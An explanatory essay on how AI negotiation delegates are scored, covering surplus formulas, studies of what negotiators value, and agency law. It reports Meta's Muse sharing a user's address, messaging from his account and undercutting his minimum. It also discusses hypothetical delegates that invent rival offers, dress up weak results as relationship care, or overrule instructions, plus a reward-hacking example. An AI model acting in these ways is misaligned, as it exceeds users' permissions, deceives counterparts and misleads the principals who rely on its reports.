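# Unstated relational, reputational and ethical interests in assessing AI negotiation delegates

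## Negotiating through an AI delegate, and how the result is scored

An AI negotiation delegate is an AI system that bargains on behalf of a person or an organisation. The user sets the task, such as selling a bicycle or disputing a bill, and the system writes the messages, makes and answers offers and, if permitted, closes the deal. Users usually state a price or a goal. They seldom add that they want to stay on good terms with the other side, protect their reputation, deal fairly and avoid lying, although many would be dismayed if the delegate ignored these interests. Whether such unstated interests should count in assessing a delegate is an open question. The usual measures leave them out. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, points out that negotiation benchmarks report how often the two sides agree and how much the user gains from the agreement.

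### Delegates in use

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent for consumers, in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists negotiating on a person's behalf among its uses, such as selling a car for more or lowering a bill. The app has since passed 10 million downloads, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*. One early user, a columnist, recounts in The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* how Muse found a cheaper plan from the columnist's own internet provider, then offered to phone the company and "ask for the retention team", the staff who try to keep customers from leaving. According to Liu, people have also begun to delegate refunds and deposits.

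Such errands can go wrong in ways that have little to do with price. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, describes one case. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, arranged a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, a message went out from Robb's account, without his knowledge, saying that he was there. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which relies on Robb's own screenshots, reports that the buyer waited outside from about 9:15 to 9:38 p.m., left upset and gave Robb a negative rating. The two later made amends.

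Muse also seemingly suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item he was selling. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press without further comment.

### The parties, the mandate and the limit

In agency law terms, Robb was the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the negotiation takes place, and Muse would be his agent. Because the software industry now uses "agent" for almost any AI system that carries out tasks, *delegate* is the clearer word for one that negotiates. The other side is the *counterpart*, which may be a person, a firm or another AI delegate.

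In December 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran Project Deal, a trial market in which AI delegates represented both buyers and sellers. Each of the 69 participating employees received a budget of $100 and offered belongings for sale, from snowboards to ping pong balls. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* reports that Claude first interviewed all the participants about what they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy and for how much. In the interview, they could also ask for a friendly or ruthless negotiator, according to *Nie zrobisz już sam zakupów. Testują nowe rozwiązanie* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, and one employee asked for a world-weary cowboy. The delegates then traded on Slack without consulting anyone and struck 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. The employees returned only to hand over the goods.

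Each employee's answers in that interview formed the delegate's *mandate*, meaning what the principal has told the delegate to seek, accept, refuse and keep private. A mandate can be much more detailed. In the scenarios that Liu wrote to test delegates, the principal names an amount that the delegate may accept on its own and a lower one that it must never go below. The delegate has to ask the principal about any offer between the two. It also needs the principal's consent to share some documents, and in nearly half the situations there is a sensitive fact that it must not mention at all. In 30% of Liu's situations, the principal raises the minimum at the third turn, so that an offer that was acceptable earlier no longer is.

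Ordinary users don't write such careful instructions, and they can misjudge what they have allowed. Robb had given Muse an "always allow" permission for his Marketplace profile, which held his pickup address, but he thought Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. In its announcement, Meta promises a check before "sensitive actions" and gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples, but not agreeing to sell something. The suggestion to take $100 less was a different kind of failure, because Robb had set a minimum and Muse did not keep to it. Robb told Muse to consult him before agreeing to a pickup, but a day late, after one had already been missed.

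A principal's *reservation value* is the worst set of terms that he or she would accept rather than walk away. In a sale, it is the lowest price the seller would take or the highest price the buyer would pay. It depends on the principal's alternatives. A landlord with three other applicants can hold out for more rent than one whose flat has been empty since spring. Negotiators normally keep their reservation value secret, because a counterpart who learns it has no need to offer anything better.

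If the seller's minimum price is higher than the buyer's maximum, no price suits both, and the negotiation should end without agreement, in an *impasse*. An impasse is a loss only if some deal would have left both sides better off. In a tenth of Liu's scenarios, no deal is possible within the mandate, so walking away is the only right result.

How much better off the parties end up depends partly on what they are bargaining about. When only the price is open, they divide a fixed sum, so each extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. Negotiation scholars call this distributive bargaining. When several terms are open, the parties can sometimes enlarge the sum before dividing it, which is called integrative bargaining. Suppose someone selling a car also has a set of winter tyres that would fetch $50, and the buyer would otherwise pay $300 for the same tyres in a shop. If the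 seller adds them to the deal for $200, the seller gains $150 and the buyer saves $100. A delegate that negotiated only the price of the car would miss this combined gain of $250.

### The surplus score

An invented case shows how an evaluator turns such a result into a number. A freelance designer sends an AI delegate to agree the price of a contract with a regular client. The designer would rather turn the job down than accept less than $8,000. The client would pay up to $10,000, though the designer does not know this. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no contract, so the delegate and the client are bargaining over a range of $2,000. The designer's only instruction to the delegate is to "get a good price".

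The designer's *surplus* is the amount by which the agreed terms beat the reservation value. A contract at $9,200 brings a surplus of $1,200. The *surplus score* divides that amount by the largest surplus that was there to be won:

surplus score = (v − r) / (v* − r)

Here v is the value of the agreement to the principal, r is the reservation value and v* is the best value achievable. The score is 0 if the parties reach no agreement. Liu uses this formula and defines v* as the best value that a faithful delegate, one that respects the principal's limit, authority and secrets, could reach in the scenario. For the designer, r is $8,000 and v* is $10,000.

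| Result of the negotiation | Designer's surplus | Surplus score |
|---|---|---|
| Contract at $10,000 | $2,000 | 1.0 |
| Contract at $9,800 | $1,800 | 0.9 |
| Contract at $9,200 | $1,200 | 0.6 |
| Contract at $8,000 | $0 | 0.0 |
| No agreement | none | 0.0 |
| Contract at $7,500 | −$500 | −0.25 |

A contract at exactly $8,000 and no contract at all both score 0, because $8,000 is the designer's reservation value, the point at which a principal has nothing to gain by signing. A deal below that price scores below 0, because the designer would have done better to refuse. Muse's suggested price would also have scored below 0 if a buyer had agreed to it and the minimum Robb set was truly the least he would accept.

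The formula also works for buyers, whose limit is above the best price. If the limit r is $10,000 and the best price v* is $8,000, a price of $9,800 gives the client a score of 0.1. The designer's score and the client's add up to 1 at every price in the range because the two parties are dividing a fixed sum.

Dividing by the available surplus lets an evaluator compare negotiations of very different sizes. A delegate that sells a used bicycle for $30 above the floor, when the most it could have gained was $60, scores 0.5, the same as one that gains $1,000 on the designer's contract. The evaluator can then average scores over hundreds of negotiations, and averaging favors delegates that know when to settle. A delegate that scores 0.9 in half its negotiations and drives the counterpart away in the rest averages 0.45, which is lower than the average of one that settles at 0.6 every time.

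Liu ran simple rule-based programs to mark out the extremes. A program that never conceded reached agreement in 3% of scenarios and averaged 0.02. One that took the first offer always reached a deal, but nearly always one worse than the principal's limit, and averaged −1.48. A more careful program produced useful evidence, asked before accepting doubtful offers, and kept its limit secret. It averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit and changed nothing else, the average fell to zero, because the scripted counterpart then offered exactly that amount and would not move. Current language models, Liu notes, often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, so revealing it may do less harm in practice. The 17 language models in the same test averaged between −0.34 and 0.32. All had openly released weights and ran with extended reasoning off or set low.

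All these figures depend on knowing v*. Liu knows it because Liu wrote the counterpart. Nobody can look up the highest price that Robb's buyer would have paid, and a real client will not announce a ceiling of $10,000. Project Deal avoided this problem by comparing the prices that different models got for the same items. Anthropic ran the market in four parallel versions. In two, its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, acted for everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. When Opus and Haiku sold the same item in different versions, Opus got $3.64 more on average, Spider's Web reports, a sizeable gap in a market where the mean price was about $20. One laboratory-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Most people with the weaker delegate did not know that they had done worse.

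Surplus is worth measuring because a principal who is not in the room cannot tell a fair result from a poor one by looking at the contract. A delegate that reports a closed deal may have obtained only half the money it could have.

But the formula counts only what the evaluator has already valued. In the designer's case, the evaluator takes v from the price. In the car sale, someone must first decide what the tyres are worth to the seller. If nobody does, a delegate that found the extra $150 scores no higher than one that missed it. Similarly, the negative rating Robb received would not change his score for the keyboard. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider habit of this kind. Many AI products use measures such as engagement or task completion as proxies for users' interests, but these do not fully capture whether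 a result matches what the user intended. Surplus is a better measure than those because it at least starts from something the principal wants.

By that measure, the designer should prefer a delegate that returns with $9,800 to one that returns with $9,200, a substantial difference of $600, or 0.3 on the scale. The score is the same whether the client is happy with the deal or signs it and decides to hire another designer next time. The instruction "Get a good price" doesn't mention the next job, but it doesn't mention the $8,000 floor either, and every evaluator would readily include the floor in the formula. What else would the designer have cared about, and should the score include it?

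## What people want from a negotiation besides its terms

If asked a week later what had mattered in the negotiation, the designer would probably mention more than the fee. In *What do people value when they negotiate*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) asked people who had recently negotiated what had mattered to them and turned the answers into a questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory. *Subjective value* is their term for how negotiators feel afterwards about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship.

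### Building the Subjective Value Inventory

Curhan and colleagues ran four studies, which they also describe in an earlier working paper. They began by surveying 103 people: 43 students, 32 members of the public who answered notices around Boston, and 28 union and management negotiators. Each person recalled one business and one personal negotiation from the past year, listed everything that had mattered in it, and rated each item from 1 (not very important) to 7 (extremely important). Coders sorted the answers into 20 categories, ranging from money to religious duty. The table shows some of the results for business negotiations, which accounted for about half of the answers.

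| What people listed | Share of all answers | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Terms without a number, such as quality | 15.8% | 5.4 |
| Terms with a number, such as price | 9.2% | 5.4 |
| Respect | 3.1% | 5.2 |
| Fairness | 1.8% | 5.9 |
| Morality, ethics or religion | 1.1% | 6.7 |
| Quality of the relationship | 0.9% | 5.8 |
| Trust | 0.9% | 6.3 |
| Saving face | 0.4% | 3.3 |

People mentioned the terms of the deal far more often than anything else, but half of them listed no terms. Those who did list terms rated them about as highly as their other concerns (5.38 versus 5.31 in business negotiations).

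The 6.7 for morality is weak evidence of how much people in general value it. It rests on about ten of some 900 answers, and people who mention morality unprompted are presumably those who care about it most. Priorities also varied between groups, with trust appearing in 16.4% of the professional negotiators' lists but only 1.6% of the public's. The survey gives better evidence that people think of terms first, whether or not terms matter most to them, and their instructions to a delegate are likely to contain whatever they think of first.

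To find out how the 20 categories fit together, the researchers wrote two examples of each on cards. They asked 15 members of the Program on Negotiation, a research consortium at Harvard, to sort the 40 cards into piles of similar items. Cards counted as close if most of the experts had put them in the same pile, and this produced four clusters. The cluster for feelings about the self unexpectedly included doing the "right thing" and treating third parties well, along with saving face, while the relationship cluster included sparing the counterpart's feelings.

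The researchers then drafted 66 questions and used the answers of 141 business students to choose the best 16, four for each cluster. Answers from another 272 students fitted the same four clusters. Respondents answer each question on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Factor | One of its four questions |
|---|---|
| Instrumental outcome | How satisfied are you with your own outcome? |
| Self | Did you behave according to your own principles and values? |
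| Process | Do you feel your counterpart listened to your concerns? |
| Relationship | Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart? |

Feelings about the process and the relationship were so closely correlated (0.83, where 1 is perfect) that the researchers treat them as two parts of a broader factor, rapport. Answers to the four questions about the self were the least consistent with one another.

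The last study tested whether answers to the inventory predict what people do later. In randomly matched pairs, 104 business students negotiated the sale of recycling equipment, earned points for the terms they reached and filled in the inventory. Their points correlated only weakly with their feelings about the outcome (0.25), and not detectably with the other three factors. Weeks later, the students rated their former counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grade. Those who had reported more subjective value gave higher ratings (a standardised coefficient of 0.42), but the points they had won did not detectably predict their ratings (0.05).

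In that classroom, the terms of a deal did little to predict whether someone would choose to work with the same person again. Price may matter more to a client who is spending real money, and Curhan and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold when more is at stake. Even in the classroom, both sides' feelings and points together explained only 15% of the variation in the ratings.

Another limitation when a delegate does the bargaining is that the inventory records only feelings. Suppose the designer's delegate invents a rival offer to push the client up to $9,800. The designer would never have agreed to the lie, but neither the designer nor the client finds out about it. Both could then sincerely give high ratings, the designer for having acted on principle and the client for trusting the designer.

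### Means, end or side constraint

How much money the delegate should give up for the client's sake depends on why the designer cares about the client.

One reason is that the client may come back. Suppose the next job would bring the designer a surplus of $3,000. The client will offer it with a probability of 80% after a friendly deal at $9,200, but only 50% after hard bargaining up to $9,800. The expected surplus over both jobs is:

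- at $9,200: $1,200 + 0.8 × $3,000 = $3,600
- at $9,800: $1,800 + 0.5 × $3,000 = $3,300

The lower price is better by $300. If the next job would bring only $1,000, the higher price would be better by $300. If the client were about to retire, there would be no next job to protect, so the delegate should take the $9,800. The relationship in this example is a *means* to future income, so its value depends on a forecast of future work.

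Such forecasts have some support. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) found that negotiators who felt better after one round earned more in the next. *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences* argues on practical grounds that negotiators should care how both sides feel, because those feelings have objective consequences. Because this argument depends on future consequences, it gives the designer no reason to be generous to a client who is about to retire.

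The designer might want to be generous anyway. Perhaps this client gave the designer a first job years ago, and the designer would happily forgo $400, but not $600, to see the client pleased with the deal. The client's satisfaction is then an *end*. The designer still trades it off against price, but at a rate that depends on how much the designer cares and stays the same if the client retires. Curhan and colleagues illustrate this kind of value with O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", in which a husband and wife each sell their most prized possession to buy the other a gift. Each sacrifice makes the other's gift useless, so both lose financially, but few readers would say the couple had gained nothing.

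Honesty can work differently from either. Suppose the client will pay $9,800 only if told that another firm has offered the designer that much, which is false. A designer who refuses to lie at any price doesn't need to work out whether $600 is enough to justify it. The delegate must find the best price it can get without lying. Philosophers call this kind of limit a *side constraint*. It restricts how the delegate pursues the price but doesn't cap the price, so if the client offers $9,800 after an honest account of the work, the delegate should accept.

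This difference affects how an evaluator would have to change the surplus score. Means and ends can enter the formula as additions to v, the value of the agreement, but a side constraint removes options before anything is added up. An evaluator could try to imitate a side constraint by deducting, say, $5,000 for every lie. On the designer's contract, where the whole range is $2,000, a delegate that maximised the adjusted score would never lie. On a contract with $50,000 at stake, it would lie whenever the lie brought in more than $5,000. Some people's scruples do work that way. They would not lie for $600 but would lie to save their business. They treat honesty as an end that a large enough gain can outweigh, so in small deals they behave just like someone who would never lie.

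### Why principals leave these interests out

Some interests seem too obvious to mention. A designer who asked a human assistant to negotiate the fee would not add "and don't make anything up", and doing so might offend the assistant.

Other interests are hard to put into words. The designer might see at once that a draft message was too pushy for this client, yet be unable to write a rule in advance that separated pushy from firm. Curhan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their survey, since people may hold values they cannot find by introspection.

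Many interests become relevant only when an opportunity turns up. Midway through the negotiation, the client might mention that a colleague has fallen ill and that the work must be finished by Friday. The delegate could then charge much more. When writing the instruction, the designer had no reason to consider whether they would want to profit from the illness. Similarly, Matt Robb, whose keyboard Muse sold on Facebook Marketplace, had little reason to forbid a message telling a waiting buyer that Robb was there.

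People keep other interests hidden out of embarrassment. The designer may badly want the client's approval, or be afraid of seeming greedy, and would rather not type either into an app. Curhan and colleagues used confidential written questionnaires partly because people are more candid on paper than face to face. Even so, saving face in a business negotiation made up only 0.4% of all answers and received the lowest importance rating in the table. People may care little about saving face, or they may dislike admitting that they care.

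Not every principal has unstated interests. Some who ask for a good price want only that, and their instruction may be word for word the same as the designer's.

### Three harder cases

Suppose someone sells a used bicycle for cash to a stranger passing through town. The two will never meet again and nobody will leave a rating, so the seller has almost nothing to gain from the buyer's goodwill. An honest seller still would not lie about the brakes, and some sellers would also want the stranger to get a decent deal. Curhan and colleagues point to bargaining experiments in which people give up money to be fair to someone whose identity they do not know. A delegate that became ruthless whenever it recognised a one-off sale would suit sellers who value honesty and kindness only for what they gain in return, but it would misrepresent other sellers.

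If the buyer is a colleague, the seller might ask $50 less than the bicycle would fetch elsewhere, whether in hope of a later favour, out of affection, or because the rest of the office will hear about it. The delegate should present the discount differently depending on the motive. A seller who wants a favour or a reputation for generosity needs the colleague to know that the price is low, while one who is acting out of affection may prefer not to mention it. If the brakes are worn, an honest seller should still say so, despite the discount.

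The most awkward principal is one who wants to seem fair without being fair. Such a seller would like the colleague to believe that the going rate is $300 when it is $220. This is a genuine reputational interest, since it concerns what the colleague thinks of the seller, and the seller has good reason not to state it. Curhan and colleagues allow for such people when they distinguish subjective value from justice itself, noting that a negotiator can be pleased with an outcome that is admittedly unfair. If fidelity means advancing the interests that principals actually have, counting the unstated ones will sometimes make a delegate less honest. Whether a delegate should serve this seller's interest is a separate question from whether the seller has it.

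### Caring too much about the relationship

Some negotiators concede more than the relationship is worth to them. *Negotiators who give too much* (Amanatullah, Morris and Curhan, 2008) connects this with *unmitigated communion*, a concern for others so strong that people neglect themselves. The paper links the trait to anxiety about relationships and to economic costs in both distributive and integrative bargaining.

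When only the price is open, every dollar that an anxious seller gives up goes to the buyer, but when several terms are open, anxiety can leave both sides worse off. The car seller with the spare winter tyres might not offer them for fear of seeming grasping, and both seller and buyer would then miss their share of the $250 gain.

In one experiment, the setting alone produced this pattern. In *Relational accommodation in negotiation*, Curhan, Neale and colleagues (2008) had pairs of strangers negotiate terms of employment within an imaginary company, which they described as egalitarian to some pairs and hierarchical to others. The pairs in the egalitarian company reached less efficient deals, leaving more of the possible joint gain unclaimed, but formed better relationships. Pairs of women also reached lower joint economic outcomes than pairs of men.

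Negotiators can sometimes build good relations without accepting worse economic terms. The Persistent's *What If Women Aren't Actually Worse Negotiators* reports on research in which women did as well as men economically and built better relations with the other side. Participants were more willing to negotiate with the women again, even in experiments where they did not know their counterpart's gender.

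Rapport with the other side can also make a negotiator more willing to act unethically. *The Dark Side of Rapport* (2011) studied people who negotiated as agents and found that high rapport brought more satisfaction and trust but also more unethical behaviour. Reminding negotiators beforehand that their actions can have lasting effects on their reputations reduced the unethical behaviour and kept the benefits. A delegate told only to keep the client happy could therefore serve the designer's relational interest but break the designer's rule against lying.

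The designer could give too much, for example by agreeing to $8,000. Suppose this raised the chance of the next $3,000 job from 80% to 85%. The designer would have given up $1,200 compared with the friendly deal at $9,200, for an expected gain of $150. Even if the conversation was pleasant, that is a bad bargain unless the designer also cares a great deal about the client's budget.

A delegate also cannot avoid the error by copying what its principal would have done. A designer who always concedes too early and regrets it may be using a delegate for that reason.

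## Whether fidelity covers interests the principal never stated

A delegate that invents a rival offer and returns with $9,800 has carried out the designer's only instruction, but in a way the designer finds shameful. On a narrow view, *fidelity* means carrying out the mandate, so the delegate was faithful. On a wide view, fidelity is how well a delegate advances its principal's actual interests, so the lie was unfaithful even though nobody had forbidden it.

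The argument for the wide view has three premises:

1. A delegate should advance its principal's interests in the negotiation.
2. Those interests include some that the principal has not stated.
3. The delegate can often know what they are.

If all three hold, a delegate that neglects an unstated interest it could have known about is unfaithful. Each premise is open to dispute.

### Instructions, wishes and best interests

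A delegate may owe the person who hires it nothing beyond doing the job it was given. The designer asked for help with a price, not for someone to look after their interests in general. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, gives this objection to the first premise some legal support by describing an agent as an extension of the principal. A trustee is instead a substitute who must act in someone else's best interests.

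But even an extension of the designer has to work out what the designer wants. DeMott was the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American common-law rules published by the American Law Institute. The first Restatement of Agency dates from 1933, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Courts consult the series as a secondary authority but need not follow it. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) notes that the court cited the third Restatement in a case about whether terms displayed on shingle packaging bind homeowners whose roofers ordered the shingles and opened the packaging.

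Three rules in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) matter most here. Under section 8.01, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Section 8.09 requires the agent to stay within its *actual authority* and obey lawful instructions. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to take an action if, at the time, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it to do so.

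Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, explains when such a belief is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, it may act on that meaning. Otherwise it must read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it knows about and its duty of loyalty. In the casebook's example, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console.

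In a harder example from the casebook, a photographer authorises his business manager to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. One cheque has a line on the back stating that whoever endorses it gives up all claims against the publisher. The manager believes that she may deposit cheques but not bind the photographer in other ways. The casebook leaves readers to decide whether she may release the claims. By the test in section 2.02 she probably may not, because she does not think the photographer wants her to, even though he told her to endorse cheques.

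The invented rival offer is a similar case. An instruction to "get a good price" does not authorise every act that raises the price, and a delegate has no authority to tell a lie if it has good reason to think the designer would object.

These rules give less support to a delegate that accepts a lower price than it could get. They limit what an agent may do in the principal's name, and a delegate that settles for $9,200 to please the client has done nothing the designer would be ashamed of. It may still have failed to act for the designer's benefit. Section 8.01 does not equate benefit with money, but the delegate would need some evidence that the designer valued the client's goodwill at $600 or more.

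The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so its rules can serve as a model for AI delegates but are not settled law for them. They suggest a more modest first premise, that a delegate should serve its principal's interests as the principal sees them, and only those the negotiation affects. This premise answers the worry about guardianship without limiting the delegate to the literal words of the instruction.

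### What silence in a mandate means

The designer could easily have typed "and don't lie", so the omission might seem to show that the designer doesn't care. That would undermine the second premise.

Economists who study contracts have good reasons to doubt that people are indifferent to whatever they leave unstated. A *complete contract* would specify what each side must do in every possible circumstance, and in practice nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) list the reasons in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Like the designer, people writing a contract may fail to foresee a circumstance or to word a term properly. They may also decide that a circumstance isn't worth the effort of thinking through, or leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later or because raising the point would reveal private information.

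Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. In one of their examples, a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Neither side means that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop.

Sitkoff (2013) makes the same point about human agents, whose principals can rarely tell them in advance what to do in all future circumstances. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield extend it to the *reward function*, the formula that scores an AI system's actions during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such mistakes in choosing the reward as routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies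 the argument to language models, whose developers cannot define the right reward for every possible input and output.

A defender of the narrow view also has to read unstated terms into the mandate, such as the $8,000 floor. The defender can reply that the floor concerns price, which the designer asked about, while honesty is a separate subject. But the buyer of the peas mentioned only quantity, price and date, and nobody doubts that the buyer also cared whether the peas were edible.

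The second premise is therefore safe as a claim about most principals, though not about any particular one.

### What a delegate can know

A delegate that has received one sentence from the designer knows very little about the designer. This is a serious objection to the third premise, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example partly answers it.

A robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes. When a vase is later in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person whose contract also didn't mention the vase would walk around it, because she knows how people generally react to breakages, even if she doesn't know how her employer feels about the vase. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job, damage her reputation or feel guilty. Lawyers would say that her contract contains an *implied term* against breaking things, which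 comes from the surrounding customs and laws.

In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, the robot would need to predict which actions a particular community would condemn, as people do, rather than follow a fixed list of such terms. The right answer changes with the setting. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, though those patients may care a great deal if it is sacred to them.

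A delegate with that ability could tell that most people would object to an invented rival offer, but not whether this designer would happily give up $400 to please the client who gave them their first job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms as a different task from learning an individual's preferences. The third premise is therefore much stronger for common side constraints, such as honesty, than for the value of a particular relationship, which varies widely from person to person.

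The delegate can also ask the principal, as Claude did in the interviews before trading began in Anthropic's *Project Deal*. The designer's delegate could ask at the start whether the designer hopes to work with the client again. If the client later mentions that a colleague has fallen ill, the delegate could check with the designer before raising the price. Not knowing about an interest is a poor excuse when the delegate could have asked, but a delegate that asked about everything would leave the designer doing most of the negotiating.

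When the delegate has no hint of an interest and no reason to ask, neglecting it is bad luck. The argument's conclusion covers only interests the delegate could reasonably have known about.

### The case for keeping to the mandate

Even if the argument succeeds, there are practical reasons to hold a delegate only to its mandate. The designer can predict what such a delegate will do, and an evaluator can check whether it did so. In his benchmark, Liu counts a breach of loyalty whenever the delegate agrees to terms worse than the principal's current limit. A program can find every such breach in the negotiation record without anyone having to judge what the principal values.

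Delegates also have trouble with explicit limits. Across the 17 models Liu tested, 48% of agreements broke at least one of the duties he scored. One might reasonably want a delegate to follow written instructions reliably before it tries to serve interests the principal never stated.

A delegate that guesses at values can also become paternalistic. It might decide that the designer's friendship with the client is worth more than $600 when the designer needs the money for rent. In DeMott's terms, a delegate that interprets an ambiguous instruction by considering what the designer probably wants is still acting as an extension. One that ignores "push for every dollar" because it thinks the designer will regret it has become a substitute, and a human agent who did so would be in breach under section 8.09. The wide view does not allow a delegate to overrule a clear, lawful instruction, but most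 instructions are vague, which makes it harder to tell whether a delegate is interpreting them or overruling them.

Weak bargaining is a more awkward problem because a delegate can pass it off as concern for the relationship. Suppose the delegate settles at $9,200 because it failed to notice that the client would pay more, then tells the designer it was protecting the relationship. The contract would be the same if that were true, so the contract alone can't settle the question. Sitkoff traces the problem of controlling agents to their discretion over actions that the principal cannot fully observe, and the wide view gives a delegate more of that discretion. A self-interested human agent might use it to hide laziness, but an AI delegate can give a flattering explanation for a poor result without any such motive, and its developer might be glad to accept it.

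Sitkoff thinks cutting back discretion is inadequate because the principal cannot write enough instructions to replace it. A better safeguard would be to make the delegate record, before it concedes, the interest it is protecting, the evidence that the designer has that interest, and roughly how much money it is giving up. An evaluator could then reject a reason like "the client seemed nice" and accept one like "the designer said this client provides half of each year's work".

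Checking only what is easy to check also causes problems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic research about workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Paying mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to tell customers that their cars need repairs when they don't. Paying teachers by test scores leads to more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. In such cases it can be better to weaken or even remove the reward for the measurable task. A developer who trained or chose delegates purely on the prices they negotiated would similarly favour any delegate that lied successfully.

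The narrow view therefore works better as a minimum than as a full account of fidelity. Under both views, a delegate that breaks a stated limit is unfaithful. Where no stated limit applies, the evidence a delegate needs should depend on the action it is considering. It can assume that a principal would not want it to lie, because most people share that constraint and the delegate can ask if in doubt. Before giving up several hundred dollars for a client's goodwill, it should have some evidence about this principal and this client.

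### What the principal wants and what the counterpart is owed

The delegate should not invent a rival offer because the designer would not want it to, and because the client has a claim not to be deceived, whatever the designer wants. Only the first reason concerns fidelity. The two are easy to confuse because they usually support the same conduct, and because the same social norms often support both. The worker who walks around the vase may be respecting her employer's wishes or the rights of the vase's owner.

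The reasons diverge if the designer adds "I don't care how you do it" to the principal's instruction. Most people who say this mean that they don't want to discuss tactics. A homeowner who says it to a builder is not giving permission to use stolen bricks. By the standard of section 2.02, a reasonable delegate would conclude that it may choose its own arguments and opening price, but not that it may lie.

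Agency law also limits what such a general remark can permit. DeMott points out that a broad grant of authority can bind a principal to deals the principal later regrets. Consent to disloyalty, however, must be much more specific. Under section 8.06, the consent must concern a particular act or a type of act that the principal could expect, and the agent must first disclose the important facts. "I don't care how you do it" would therefore not allow a human agent to take a secret commission from the client.

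Now suppose the delegate asks whether this includes inventing a rival offer, and the designer says yes. The designer then has no unstated wish for honesty for the delegate to respect. If the client is also unlikely to find out, the lie poses little risk to the designer's reputation, and a delegate that refuses to tell it is less faithful to the designer. The delegate may still be right to refuse, because of what it owes the client or because professional rules or its developer's honesty rules forbid the lie.

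The Restatement requires obedience only to lawful instructions, so a human agent could refuse to commit fraud without breaching any duty to the principal. But much hard bargaining is lawful. If the designer tells the delegate to charge double because the client's colleague is ill, a faithful delegate would normally do so. Anyone who thinks this is wrong has to argue that it wrongs the client, because the designer has no complaint.

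It also matters who can release the delegate from a restraint. The designer can give up a preference for gentle bargaining, but only the client can give up the client's claim to honesty. Two antique dealers might give up that claim against each other if both treat false talk of other buyers as a normal part of bargaining. By contrast, the client has no claim to the $400 that a grateful designer would gladly forgo, so the delegate's only reason to offer it is fidelity to the designer.

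An evaluator should therefore score fidelity and honesty separately. A delegate that refuses to lie for a designer who would hate the lie has been both faithful and honest. If the designer sincerely ordered the lie, the same refusal counts for honesty and against fidelity. The distinction also matters to users, because if a delegate tells the designer "I held back because you would want me to" when it was following its developer's rule, the designer can't know that the developer set the limit.

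### Anthropic's reported talks with law firms

Both kinds of restraint appear in a Financial Times report published on 18 October, *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's summary, Anthropic is asking law firms how lawyers represent their clients in negotiations while "honouring fair outcomes". It is also considering what it calls "negotiating norms" for delegates whose users have conflicting interests. The story relies on unnamed sources, two of them familiar with Anthropic's thinking, and the company declined to comment.

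Lawyers are a natural model because they work under both kinds of restraint. A lawyer may hold back because the client wants to keep a business partner, or because professional rules forbid a lie the client would welcome. The phrase "fair outcomes" could refer to either kind of restraint. A norm of fairness helps a delegate serve users who want fair deals. If Anthropic imposed the norm on users who don't want it, it would protect the other side, and the company would need to justify it on those grounds.

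Some of the reported questions are clearly about fidelity. One source said Anthropic is weighing how often a delegate should check back with its user, and how wary it should be of other AI systems without becoming paranoid. Another, according to Clubic, said the company had explored having users sign a document confirming the delegate's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares this to a power of attorney. Such a document would help settle disputes about what the designer told the delegate, but not about what the designer left out, unless someone had asked before the designer signed.

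In September 2026, Anthropic also published an experiment in which 201 employees swapped books through Claude delegates. Half of the delegates were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, Clubic reports, but the ruthless delegates scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the stronger Claude Opus model instead of Haiku raised the score by 0.12.

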